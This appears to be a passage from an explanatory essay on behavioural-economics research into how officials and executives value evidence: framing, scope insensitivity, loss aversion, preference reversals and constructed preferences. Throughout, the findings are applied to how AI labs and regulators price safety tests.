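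Participants in all three groups gave some weight to precision, but too little, which could lead them to pay similar prices for studies of very different quality. In the example, the precise study reduces the expected squared error of the official's estimate two and a half times as much as the imprecise one. Participants responded more to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals, so the value officials put on a safety test might also depend on which one they see.

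Participants also updated more on good news than on bad news. Vivalt and Coville calculate that the two biases together could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than a person who started with the same beliefs and updated correctly would expect. The biased person's 95% interval for the effect would also be 31% narrower. This overconfidence makes further research look less valuable, because someone with an interval that narrow would think a perfect study could remove less than half the squared error that it really could.

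Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers, even though they were less familiar with the programs. But Vivalt and Coville found no significant differences in bias between the groups, so hiring people with research training might not fix the bias. Only 31% of eligible workshop attendees completed the survey, mostly because the interviewers had to fit it into breaks.

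It is uncertain whether a lab executive would also overreact to good news, such as a clean test result. *Belief updating* describes an experiment on purely financial decisions in which people showed no bias towards good news and updated almost correctly on average. The officials may have cared more about the programs than the experiment's participants cared about their bets. If that explains the difference, people who have spent years building a model could be especially prone to the bias.

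Bad news can also change how much officials want to learn in the future. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List (2024) first tested whether small cash deposits would persuade Illinois residents to open college savings accounts. They emailed 150,000 people, offering some of them $10, $50 or $100, and only 21 opened an account. Briscese and List then surveyed 143 US officials and staff who work on such programs. These respondents had expected 5% of people to open an account even without a deposit. A random half saw the results of a small pilot, in which 4 of 7,500 people had opened an account.

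The officials who saw the results learned from them. When they divided a hypothetical $100,000, they gave less to expanding or repeating the program and more to trials of other ideas. But when Briscese and List invited them to a real meeting about running more experiments with universities, their average interest was 60%, compared with 67% among those who hadn't seen the results. And 4% clicked on links to learn about policy experiments, compared with 11%. Both differences are only marginally significant, and the second is between roughly three people and eight.

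If the drop in interest is real, it is hard to reconcile with the value of information. A study is valuable if it stops a government from expanding a program that doesn't work, and the officials' hypothetical budgets suggest that they understood this. Fear for their reputations could explain the drop. In a separate survey of 1,200 Americans, seeing the disappointing results didn't reduce support for policy experiments but lowered trust in the agency's competence and integrity. Officials who anticipate this have a strategic reason to avoid evaluations of their own programs, even if the public would benefit from the findings. In the study by Hjort and colleagues, nearly all the Brazilian officials bid for research, but the results were from other places, which posed less risk to their reputations.

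Briscese and List (2026) have planned a follow-up to separate the possible explanations. Some officials will see another disappointing result, and others will also read why the study is reliable. If officials lose interest only because they doubt the study, reading this should restore their interest. The survey also asks how worried officials are about criticism and budget cuts, then has them divide 100 lottery tickets between a $1,000 donation to charity and a free evaluation of a program they choose. University of Chicago researchers would conduct the evaluation and publish it, so an official who prefers the donation might dislike evaluations or might only fear publicity. Offering some officials an evaluation with private results would help distinguish these two reasons.

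## How the size and description of the payoff change the answer

Suppose every payoff in the release example were ten times as large, so that a sound model gains 1,000 and a flawed one loses 4,000. The test would then save 340 by catching flaws and lose 90 through false alarms, so an executive who cares only about the average payoff should value it at 250, up from 25. In surveys, the prices people give usually rise much less than the stakes do. Valuing a benefit at nearly the same amount when its size changes greatly is called *scope insensitivity*.

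An executive can have good reasons not to multiply their answer by ten. A company that owns only 500 would go bankrupt before losing 4,000. Even after an alarm, a 51% chance of gaining 1,000 outweighs a 49% chance of losing 500, so its executive would release anyway and the test is worth nothing. A richer but cautious company might consider a loss of 4,000 more than ten times as bad as a loss of 400, and pay more than 250 for the test. An interviewer has to know how much of the larger loss the company would bear before calling an answer insensitive.

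### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In the best-known scope experiment, from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay for nets over waste-oil ponds to stop migrating birds from drowning. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so people offered only a tenth more to save a hundred times as many birds.

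People may have pictured one bird covered in oil and chosen an amount based on how much they wanted to help it, or they may have named what they thought a decent person would give to such a cause. But the survey also described the birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population. Those shares sound alike, so someone who cared more about the species' survival than about individual birds could reasonably have given similar answers.

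### What US officials would pay for a tenfold benefit

Officials who work with program budgets have more practice. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, surveyed 191 employees of 22 US federal agencies whose jobs involved evidence about programs. The most common pay grade among them was the second highest of 15. Each official read descriptions of six invented programs and chose the most their department should pay for each one, from a list of amounts running from under $1,000 to $1 billion.

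Toma and Bell varied how many people a program reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether the reported result was the final benefit or only a step towards it. For example, a program might advertise a health group to 1 million people and get an extra 10% of them to click on the advertisement. If one in 100 of those clicks leads someone to join, and the effect lasts a year, the impact is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.01 \times 1 = 1{,}000 \text{ person-years}.$$

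The best version of a program had 1,000 times the impact of the worst. The officials' prices had an elasticity of 0.33 with respect to impact, which means that a 1% increase in impact raised the price by about 0.33%. For a tenfold increase, the price grows by a factor of

$$10^{0.33} \approx 2.1.$$

An executive who responded like these officials would raise their price for the test from 25 to about 53 if the stakes rose tenfold, even though the test would then be worth 250. A safety team could get around this by splitting its request, because ten separate tests priced at 25 each would bring in 250, while one test that does the work of all ten would bring in about 53.

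*Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*, a summary by the Office of Evaluation Sciences, the federal office that ran the survey, reports that 100% more impact raises the valuation by 33%. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* repeats this figure. Treating the elasticity of 0.33 as a simple percentage in this way works only for small changes. Doubling the impact multiplies the valuation by 2 to the power of 0.33, an increase of 26%. The Office of Evaluation Sciences gives a 90% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.45 for the elasticity, so a tenfold increase in impact could multiply the valuation by anything from 1.6 to 2.8.

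Some of this could reflect what officials want, since launching a program may bring them credit however many people it helps. To find out whether the difficulty of the task also mattered, Toma and Bell tried two decision aids. One showed two versions of the same program side by side on a screen. The other, an impact calculator, converted each possible cost into a yearly cost per person helped. For the health group, it would show that $3 million comes to $3,000 per person, which the officials could have worked out from the description.

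In the published version of their paper, Toma and Bell (2024) report that the aids raised the elasticity by 0.20 among policymakers and by 0.21 among the general public, whose elasticity started at 0.21. The table converts these figures into prices.

| | Elasticity | Price after a tenfold increase in impact | Price after a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict proportion | 1 | × 10 | × 1,000 |
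| Policymakers, no aid | 0.33 | × 2.1 | × 10 |
| Policymakers, with an aid | 0.53 | × 3.4 | × 39 |
| Public, no aid | 0.21 | × 1.6 | × 4 |
| Public, with an aid | 0.42 | × 2.6 | × 18 |

Summaries that give larger effects usually take them from the 2022 draft, which estimates the effect of each aid separately. Among policymakers, the side-by-side screen added 0.26 and the calculator added 0.20, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

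Since the aids added no facts about a program's impact, wanting credit for a launch can't be the whole explanation. A separate group of 250 Americans also thought prices should rise in proportion to impact, with a median answer that a tenfold impact should multiply the price by ten. The draft suggests that people start from a default price and adjust it only part of the way towards what the evidence implies. If an executive's default for any safety test is three weeks of delay, and the evidence gets a third of the weight on a logarithmic scale, a test that deserves 30 weeks will get about six and a half weeks, and one that deserves two days will get about ten days. This habit therefore undervalues valuable tests and overvalues trivial ones. Consistent with this, the aids worked mainly by lowering what officials would pay for the weakest programs, so a team with a weak test does best to present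 it on its own.

The most sensitive quarter of officials priced programs roughly in proportion to their impact, while the least sensitive quarter hardly distinguished between programs whose impacts differed by a factor of 1,000. With only six prices per person, chance would produce some of that spread, but officials whose survey covered their own policy area were also more sensitive. AI regulators who know their subject well might therefore do better than 0.33.

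Officials in general may be less sensitive to a program's impact than those in this sample. The study's registration, *Understanding and Improving Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Bell and Toma, 2021), set a target of 500 participants. Only 13% of those invited completed the survey, and many had been recruited through colleagues responsible for evidence. The programs were also hypothetical. Real funding decisions take months and involve other people, which could make officials more or less sensitive.

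At an elasticity of 0.33, an official would pay about a hundred times as much per person for the smallest version of a program as for one with 1,000 times the impact. Jones's calculation rules this out by using a fixed price per life. If regulators value AI risks the way this official values programs, they will spend too little on the largest dangers compared with the small ones.

### Lives saved and lives lost

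In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) tested whether people choose differently when the same payoff is described as a loss instead of a gain. They asked about 2,600 staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development to imagine a new disease that would infect 12,000 people, and to choose between two treatments. One group read that the first treatment would save 4,000 people, and that the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 12,000 and would otherwise save no one. The other group read that 8,000 people would die with the first treatment, and that the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 12,000 would.

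Of the staff who read about lives saved, 22% chose the risky treatment, compared with 65% of those who read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, mostly with students, had found 28% and 78%, so professional experience seems to do little to prevent the wording from affecting people's choices. The gap among staff remained after Banuri and colleagues accounted for whether people worked on health.

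The version about lives saved is flawed because it doesn't mention that everyone else will die. A reader could take "4,000 people will be saved" as a minimum and expect some of the others to recover, while "No one will be saved" is harder to read that way. This gives the reader a reason to choose the first treatment, and that reason disappears when the outcomes are described as deaths. Banuri and colleagues argue that the omission would instead have made the risky treatment more attractive, in which case the true effect is even larger. Either way, one missing phrase seems unlikely to account for a gap of 43 percentage points.

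Part of the gap may be the certainty effect, which makes 4,000 sure survivors more attractive and 8,000 sure deaths more repellent.

Elected politicians seem no more consistent. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave decision tasks to incumbents in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found that framing strongly affected their choices about risk. AI regulators are more often career officials, like the development staff, but politicians write the laws that regulators apply.

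Suppose a lab that expects 12 serious attacks a year faces the same kind of choice between two security plans. One will certainly stop four attacks, and the other has a one-in-three chance of stopping all 12. If the lab's managers responded like the development staff, most would pick the certain plan when the proposal was written in terms of attacks stopped, and the gamble when it was written in terms of attacks that get through. The security team writing the proposal could then influence which plan the managers picked through its choice of wording.

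### Halving a risk and removing a few points

A proposal can also state a benefit as a proportion or as an absolute number. In the release example, a mitigation that halves a 10% chance of a flaw is worth 25, while one that halves a 1% chance is worth 2.5. An executive who reads only that each "cuts the risk by half" might pay the same for both. Stating the reductions as 5 percentage points and 0.5 percentage points makes that mistake less likely.

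In 1995 Tom Fahey and colleagues asked 140 members of English health authorities how willing they were to fund breast cancer screening and a heart rehabilitation program, presenting each program's results in four ways. For screening, one version gave the relative reduction, 34% fewer deaths from breast cancer, and another gave the absolute reduction, 0.06 percentage points. The officials were most willing to fund the programs when they saw the relative reduction. Only three said they had noticed that all four versions summarized the same results.

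People sometimes care about the proportion of a problem that gets solved even when they also know the absolute number. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, students decided how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 lives if the disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 lives if it threatened 290,000. The students were in effect willing to pay about $1,100 per life for the rarer disease and $100 for the more common one. A grantmaker who thinks this way would favor a project that solves most of a small problem over one that prevents far more harm by solving a third of a large problem.

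Sometimes, though, the proportion is the right measure. Suppose 280 software teams adopt a monitoring tool, after which 200 have fewer security incidents and 80 have more. Of 120 teams without the tool, 100 have fewer incidents and 20 have more. Comparing 200 with 100 suggests that the tool helps, but only 71% of the teams with it improved, compared with 83% of those without it. Banuri and colleagues gave the development staff a table in which the raw counts were misleading in the same way. When the table was labelled as results from a skin cream trial, 65% read it correctly. When the same numbers were labelled as the effect of minimum wages on the poor, only 45% did, which is worse than guessing.

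Political views explain part of the difference. Staff who most favored equal incomes were about 6 percentage points less likely than those with neutral views to read the table correctly when it showed that minimum wages hurt the poor. Those who most favored unequal incomes did about 7 points worse than the neutral group when it showed the opposite. Executives and regulators also have strong views about whether AI is dangerous, and might misread a table of test results in the same way.

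### Adding a test and canceling one

If each week of delay costs $10 million, the executive who would wait three weeks for the tests, but cancel them only to save five, has a willingness to pay of $30 million and a willingness to accept of $50 million. Tests that cost $40 million will then go ahead if they are already in the plan but not if someone has to propose them, so whoever drafts the first schedule decides whether they are run.

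In the standard demonstration, from 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to half the students in a class. The median owner wanted $5.25 to sell, while the median student without a mug offered between $2.25 and $2.75. The usual explanation is *loss aversion*, which means that people dislike giving up a thing more than they like getting it. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 such studies in 2002 and found the gap was widest for goods people don't normally buy. Willingness to accept was about three times willingness to pay for ordinary goods, but about ten times for health and safety.

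Researchers still dispute how much of the gap loss aversion explains. When Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) taught students how the pricing mechanism worked, let them practice and kept their answers anonymous, the gap for mugs disappeared. Some people may treat a request for a price as the start of a negotiation, and so name a high price when selling and a low one when buying.

For a safety test, part of the gap can be reasonable. Canceling a scheduled test may break a public promise, worry the staff and look terrible in court if the model later causes harm. If nobody planned the test, there is no record of a cancellation. An interviewer who wants to know what the results are worth has to ask about the consequences of canceling separately.

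Sheffer and colleagues found that politicians were more likely than other people to stick with policies described as the status quo, and to keep investing in something because they had already spent money on it. If regulators are similar, they may keep requiring an old test after models have learned to recognize it and be reluctant to adopt a better one, even though they can't recover what they spent on the old test either way.

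### Choosing one project and pricing the other

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people can rank two bets one way when they choose and the opposite way when they name a price. This is *preference reversal*. A typical pair looks like this:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bet | 35 in 36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
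| Long shot | 11 in 36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people choose the likely bet but ask for more money to sell the long shot. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 students did this for every pair where they had chosen the likely bet. Two years later, the researchers found the same pattern among gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino.

If the prices are honest, the answers contradict each other. Someone who prices the long shot at $5 and the likely bet at $3.70 values the long shot more, so they should choose it over the likely bet. The contradiction probably arises because a question about dollars draws attention to the dollar amounts. When people price the long shot, they start from the $16 prize and don't lower it enough for the small chance of winning, whereas they give that chance more weight when choosing between the bets.

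Prices from the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism may not be true certainty equivalents for gambles, so the mechanism could have produced some of the reversals. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this in 1990 with a method that avoids the problem. They still found reversals, and traced about two thirds of them to overpricing of the long shot alone.

Research projects can form the same kind of pair. Suppose one project has a 90% chance of improving an existing test, a result worth $20 million. Another has a 10% chance of finding a reliable way to detect deception in AI models, a result worth $180 million. Both projects are worth $18 million on average and cost $15 million, and the grantmaker can afford only one. A grantmaker who behaved like the students would fund the test improvement if asked to choose, but might price it at $17 million and the long shot at $30 million. A foundation whose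 panel votes between proposals would then support incremental work, while one whose panel estimates each proposal's value would support long shots, even if the same people sat on both panels.

A cautious decision-maker can reasonably prefer the incremental project, and a fund with hundreds of grants can reasonably ignore the difference in risk. But neither caution nor indifference to risk justifies giving both answers.

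### Money, computing power and weeks

Running a test can require a lab to spend money, use computing power or delay a release, so an interviewer has to choose a unit for the answer. With bets, the unit of the answer seems to draw attention to matching features of the question. If the same happens here, asking for weeks might make an executive think mostly about the release schedule, while asking for dollars might make them think of the possible damage.

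Some units may also be easier to think in. The federal officials responded more than twice as strongly to how long a program's effects lasted (an elasticity of 0.58) as to how many people it reached (0.24). Toma and Bell suggest that days, months and years are easier to grasp than large numbers of people. But the general public saw the same units and responded slightly less to duration than to the number of people, so the units can't be the whole explanation.

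Answers in different units can also differ for a good reason. Suppose the tests are worth $40 million to an executive. Each of the first three weeks of delay would cost $10 million, but the fourth would cost $40 million because a competitor would release first. The executive should accept a delay of at most three and a quarter weeks, although dividing $40 million by $10 million a week gives four. Now suppose the tests need computing clusters. A cluster rents for $1 million a week, but none is available this quarter, so the tests would have to run on the lab's own clusters, each of which does $4 million worth of training a week. The executive should then give up at most ten cluster-weeks.

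The executive values the tests at $40 million in cash or ten cluster-weeks of computing power, and these two answers agree. The right exchange rate between them is the *shadow price*, which is what one more unit of a scarce resource would be worth to whoever is using it. Here the shadow price is $4 million per cluster-week, four times the rental price. An outsider who used the rental price would value the ten cluster-weeks at only $10 million and might conclude that the answers were inconsistent.

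An interviewer can check for this by asking about the resource without mentioning safety: "What would you pay for ten more cluster-weeks this quarter?" If the executive says $40 million, the chips are scarce. If the executive says $10 million, scarcity doesn't explain the difference, and the unit has probably changed the value. The interviewer should ask both questions on the same day because shadow prices change. Once new chips arrive and a cluster-week is worth only its rental price, the same executive should be willing to give up 40 of them for the same tests, even if they care no more about safety than before.

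Managers inside one company can also face different shadow prices. A research director with spare chips but no cash might offer 40 cluster-weeks but not $10 million, while a product manager with cash but no spare chips would offer the money but not the cluster-weeks. Neither manager is being inconsistent, but the company is wasting resources if it doesn't let them trade.

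## Whether inconsistent answers are mistakes

Suppose an executive would pay $40 million for a safety test that "catches nine dangerous models in ten", but only $25 million for one that "misses one in ten". The argument that this is a mistake has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The two phrases describe the same test.
2. The executive sees that they do.
3. A rational person's price for a thing doesn't depend on the wording.
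4. So at least one of the two prices is wrong.

Even if the argument works, it doesn't show which price is wrong, and both could be. It also applies only to framing effects. Someone who makes Allais's choices, or pays extra to remove the last five percentage points of a risk, is comparing options that differ. To call that a mistake, you need a further principle such as the independence axiom, and philosophers disagree about whether rational people have to accept it.

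### Whether the wording adds information

The first premise can fail because people's choice of words can convey information. In one experiment, people gave a research team more money when they read that 30 of its last 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie found in 2006 that people asked to describe a team like this were more likely to mention its successes if other teams had done worse. So a reader can reasonably guess from "30 succeeded" that the team is above average.

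The executive's two prices could both be right for the same reason. Suppose half of all safety teams are confident in their test and half have doubts they don't mention. The test is worth $52 million if the team is confident and $16 million if it isn't. Confident teams write "catches nine in ten" 80% of the time, and doubtful ones 40% of the time. The executive should then think a team is 67% likely to be confident after reading "catches", and 25% likely after reading "misses", which gives

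$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 52 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 16 = 40 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{4}\times 52 + \tfrac{3}{4}\times 16 = 25.$$

An executive may answer differently when the wording changes because they infer something about the team from the wording. An interviewer can test for this by telling the executive that a coin toss decided the wording. If the answers still differ, that inference isn't the cause.

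### Whether the executive sees the equivalence

On the second premise, Blume and colleagues propose that people choose between descriptions. In their model, an option is a small program, such as "if 90 of 100 patients survive surgery, operate; otherwise don't". Each person also has a "theory", a list of statements they take for granted. If the list doesn't include the fact that 90 survivors means 10 deaths, the error is in the person's understanding, and pointing out the fact could correct it.

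*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) also separates understanding the options from choosing between them. It calls a choice improvable if a planner with the same information and goals, but a perfect ability to find the best option, would choose differently. An improvable choice isn't always a mistake. An executive who prices a minor test in ten seconds may be off by $10,000 and still have used the time well.

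They tested whether misunderstanding explains a relative of Allais's result, the *common ratio effect*. People often prefer a sure $26 to a 90% chance of $30, but become more willing to try for the $30 when both chances are divided by five, leaving a 20% chance of $26 and an 18% chance of $30. Under expected utility, dividing both chances by the same number can't change which option is better. In the main experiment, 999 American adults made choices like these online, and many had to fill in a table of every outcome and its probability before each choice. They filled in 89% of the tables for risky choices correctly. The common ratio effect was 15 percentage points when the table was correct and 8 points when it contained errors.

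So the people who understood the gambles showed more of the effect. But the tables don't reveal every problem. When Bernheim and colleagues gave people choices without risk, where one option paid more, some filled in the table correctly and still picked the smaller amount.

### Money pumps

The usual defense of the third premise is the *money-pump argument*. Suppose the executive would pay up to $40 million for the test under the first description, and would sell it for anything above $25 million under the second. A trader could sell the executive the test for $39 million, buy it back for $26 million, and repeat the trade, making $13 million each time. People with circular preferences have the same problem. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with.

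A company can lose money this way even without a trader, who is unlikely to approach an AI lab and whose scheme an executive would probably notice after the first round. For example, one manager persuades the executive to spend $39 million on a test because it catches nine in ten. A month later, before the test has run, another manager says that it misses one in ten, and the executive cancels the contract for a refund of $26 million.

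The argument is weaker against people who break the independence axiom. They can foresee the series of trades and refuse the first one, or make a plan and stick to it. Critics reply that it is irrational to stick to a plan once you prefer something else. Defenders answer that people do this whenever they keep a promise to themselves. Someone whose price changes with the wording of the question has no such defense, because they have no reason to want the plan.

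### Departures that may be reasonable

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that people can reasonably care about more than a gamble's average utility. In her *risk-weighted expected utility*, a gamble with two outcomes is worth

$$u(\text{worse}) + r(p)\,[u(\text{better}) - u(\text{worse})],$$

where *p* is the chance of the better outcome. The function *r* describes how much the person cares about a chance of doing better than the worst case. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p².

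If the payoffs in the release example (100 or −400, with a 10% chance of a flaw) are also the utilities, the cautious executive values releasing at −400 + 0.81 × 500 = 5, instead of the expected value of 50. Cutting the risk from 10% to 5% is worth 46.25 to this executive, and cutting it from 5% to zero is worth 48.75. So this version of the theory justifies valuing the second cut about 5% more than the first. Tversky and Kahneman's decision weights made the second cut worth twice as much as the first, and justifying that would take a far more extreme *r*.

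With the same *r*, Allais's choices are consistent for anyone who values $5 million between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much as $1 million. Buchak argues in defense that a person usually makes a big decision only once. A lab that one bad release could ruin won't get the average result of a thousand releases, so its executive can reasonably give the worst case extra weight.

This caution has a strange cost. Suppose a free test is equally likely to raise the chance of a flaw to 12% or lower it to 8%. The cautious executive would withhold the model at 12%, because releasing it would be worth −12.8. Looked at beforehand, running the test therefore means a 46% chance of gaining 100, a 50% chance of nothing and a 4% chance of losing 400. The executive values this at

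$$-400 + 0.96^2 \times 400 + 0.46^2 \times 100 \approx -10,$$

compared with 5 for releasing without the test. This executive would pay 15 to avoid a free test. An executive who maximizes expected utility would release after either result and consider the test worthless but harmless. Buchak accepts that rational people may sometimes refuse free evidence, but others see this as a reason to reject her theory.

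The case for ambiguity aversion is that someone with little evidence shouldn't have to act as if the chance of a catastrophe were exactly 10%. On this view, people who make Ellsberg's choices are sensibly reluctant to bet on made-up numbers. But some ambiguity aversion may come from finding the problem difficult. De Clippel and co-authors compared it with a dislike of compound lotteries, which are gambles whose prizes are further gambles. All the chances in a compound lottery are known, so anyone can work out the overall odds by multiplying. The two tendencies went together mainly among people who found compound lotteries complex.

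A person can also have *incomplete preferences*, meaning that for some pairs of options they neither prefer one nor find them equally good. A grantmaker may be unable to rank a test for deceptive models against a database of accidents. If the grantmaker valued the two equally, adding $10,000 to the test's budget should make the test preferable. If it doesn't, the grantmaker's preferences are probably incomplete. Blume and colleagues represent such a person with a set of probabilities and utility functions instead of one of each. They suggest that a range of utilities may reflect tastes the person hasn't had time to think through.

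Suppose the executive will say only that the chance of a flaw is between 5% and 15%. Halving the risk is then worth between 12.5 and 37.5, and any price in that range is defensible. An executive who changes plans only when the change is worthwhile at every estimate in the range would pay at most 12.5 to add the mitigation but want at least 37.5 to cancel it. This resembles the usual gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept, and no trader can profit from it. But an executive who pays 35 for the mitigation under one description and gives it up for 15 under another loses 20, even though both prices are within the range.

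None of these theories by itself makes a framing effect reasonable. Risk-weighted utility depends only on outcomes and probabilities, so it stays the same when the wording changes. If an AI's preferences are incomplete, each of two different prices can be reasonable, but some ways of acting on both are not.

### Whether people have distorted preferences or make errors

How much to trust inconsistent answers also depends on what causes them. Under prospect theory, they come from stable tendencies, such as giving extra weight to small probabilities and to losses. If the theory is right, an executive who pays twice as much to remove the last five points of risk will do so every time.

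Another explanation is that people make errors because they find the questions hard. Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, define *cognitive uncertainty* as being unsure which decision is best given your own preferences. People with this uncertainty tend to respond too little when the facts change. The US officials who roughly doubled their price for a tenfold benefit may have done so because they didn't know what the programs were worth to them.

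Even errors with no direction can look like a preference. Suppose a person who maximizes expected utility slightly prefers a safe option, by a difference *d*, and chooses it with probability

$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

If *d* is 1.1, this person picks the safe option 75% of the time. Cutting every chance to a fifth also cuts *d* to a fifth, or 0.22, and the person then picks the safe option only 55% of the time. Their choices show a common ratio effect of 20 points even though their preferences don't have one. In a 2024 paper, McGranaghan and co-authors avoided this problem by asking 900 online participants for the amounts that would make two options equally good. They found no systematic common ratio preference in these valuations, and showed how noise could produce the effect in the same people's choices. So the 15-point effect that Bernheim and colleagues found among people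 who understood the gambles may still be partly noise.

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) compared how people value lotteries with how they value equivalent payments that carry no risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 with $25 inside and 10 with nothing. A lottery paid the contents of one random box, while a "mirror" paid the average of all the boxes, which in this example is a certain $22.50. People undervalued both when most boxes held money and overvalued both when few did. Those who misjudged the lotteries most also tended to misjudge the mirrors most. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like probability weighting is a mistake people make when something is hard to value.

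Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu re-analysed the data and attributed the results to a confusing experiment. Simonsohn's post on the blog Data Colada reports that 75% of participants made errors on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median participant valued mirrors correctly but still valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. About 21% of all participants valued a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Careless answers can also produce the pattern prospect theory predicts. Someone who picks a random number between $0 and $25 will say $12.50 on average, which is too much for a lottery or mirror worth $2.50 and too little for one worth $22.50.

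Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the comprehension questions were meant to teach participants the rules, and that errors fell sharply as participants worked through them. He also showed that even participants who made no errors misvalued mirrors on average, and that about three quarters of their deviations were in the direction prospect theory predicts. The median doesn't show this because it ignores how far off the others were. That point is fair, but it doesn't rule out carelessness, since random answers would also tend to err in that direction.

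Bernheim and colleagues provide better evidence because they checked how people understood each choice. Their riskless questions compared a stated dollar amount with one people had to calculate. In 12% of cases, people's tables showed that they had mistaken a riskless question for a gamble. In those cases, they chose the stated amount 71% of the time and showed a "common ratio effect" of 23 points. In the other cases, the figures were 53% and 4 points, close to the 50% and zero expected from someone who calculates correctly. Most of the resemblance between risky and riskless choices in this experiment therefore came from people mistaking riskless questions for gambles, so it doesn't show that choices about real risks are mistakes.

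Part of the dispute is about what "preference" means. Oprea uses the word only for a ranking that reflects what is good for the person. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (Wakker, 2025), Peter Wakker points out that Kahneman and Tversky never claimed the patterns were rational. In 1979 they wrote that such departures from expected utility must have "normatively unacceptable consequences", and they based their theory on general principles of perception. Wakker argues that finding the same patterns without risk supports prospect theory, and that complexity helps explain it.

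Enke and Graeber disagree with Bernheim and colleagues about what people mean when they say they are unsure. Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they weren't fully confident in their risky choices, and in half the cases the main reason was that they couldn't know what they would win. That would make low confidence a poor sign of error. Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people and added a question. Of those who said they couldn't know what they would win, 74% said this made it hard to tell which choice was best.

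Enke and Graeber analysed 948 choices between a sure amount and a gamble. Participants faced each choice five times in a row, and contradicted themselves more often when the gamble's outcomes were more spread out. Fixed preferences can't explain why someone would answer the same question differently a moment later, unless that person was almost indifferent between the options. As a middle position, Enke and Graeber propose that unusual choices may be what people do when they have imperfect information about what is best for them, rather than mistakes or signs of unusual preferences.

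### Values made up during the question

A third explanation is that people have no value to report until somebody asks. Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct their preferences while answering, and John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade developed the idea in 1999. Someone may know what they would pay for a cup of coffee, but few people have a price in mind for a test that finds deceptive models. They build an answer from whatever the question brings to mind, which would explain why people choose one bet and put a higher price on the other.

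If this is right, neither answer misreports an existing value. But the answers can still be a poor basis for spending money, because someone who acts on both may end up worse off.

The three explanations lead to different predictions about an executive who gets more time, training or a repeated question:

| Explanation | More time | Training | The same question again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable but distorted preferences | Little change | Little change, unless the executive decides to overrule the preference | The same answer |
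| Noise and complexity | Fewer errors and a stronger response to the stakes | Fewer errors, especially if it makes the calculation easier | Answers that vary around some value |
| Constructed values | New considerations, which could move the price either way | A price that depends on the method the executive learned | The same answer if the executive remembers it, and possibly a new one otherwise |

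Averaging several answers would help with random errors, but not if the executive starts from three weeks of delay every time and adjusts too little. Constructed values, which the executive forms only when asked, are the hardest to detect by repeating the question, because an executive who remembers the first answer will seem to have had a firm value all along. To detect them, an interviewer would have to ask different executives different first questions and see whether their later answers differ too.

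The evidence suggests that people's inconsistent answers are partly mistakes and partly real preferences. When someone answers the same question differently on different occasions, the change is probably noise, but the preference for certainty among people who understand the gambles may be partly genuine. Nearly all of this evidence comes from students and online participants choosing between small sums. Executives may calculate better, but the questions they face are also much harder.

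### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published experiments in which people's answers were consistent with each other but seemed to start from a random number. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. The fifth of students with the highest numbers would pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest would pay $16. Yet almost all the students priced the keyboard higher than a cordless trackball, and the better of two wines higher than the other.

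Ariely and colleagues called this *coherent arbitrariness*. In another experiment, they asked students how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Students who first considered a payment of 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, while those who first considered 10 cents wanted about 40. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer, but their prices didn't converge after they heard it repeatedly. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis later found only weak effects of random starting numbers in similar experiments in 2012, so the size of the distortion is uncertain.

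Suppose a grantmaker is asked whether a filter for dangerous requests is worth $5 million, and then prices the filter at $10 million, a test for deceptive models at $20 million and an accident database at $5 million. If the first question had mentioned $50 million instead, the prices might have been $20 million, $40 million and $10 million. The test is worth twice the filter and four times the database in both sets, so checking the ratios within either set would reveal no inconsistency. But if the test costs $30 million, the grantmaker would fund it only after being asked the $50 million question.

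## Procedures that make valuations consistent

A grantmaker can base all their prices on an arbitrary number and still pass every check on the ratios between those prices. An interviewer can find more errors by asking for the beliefs behind a price, calculating the price those beliefs imply, and showing the grantmaker where the two prices differ.

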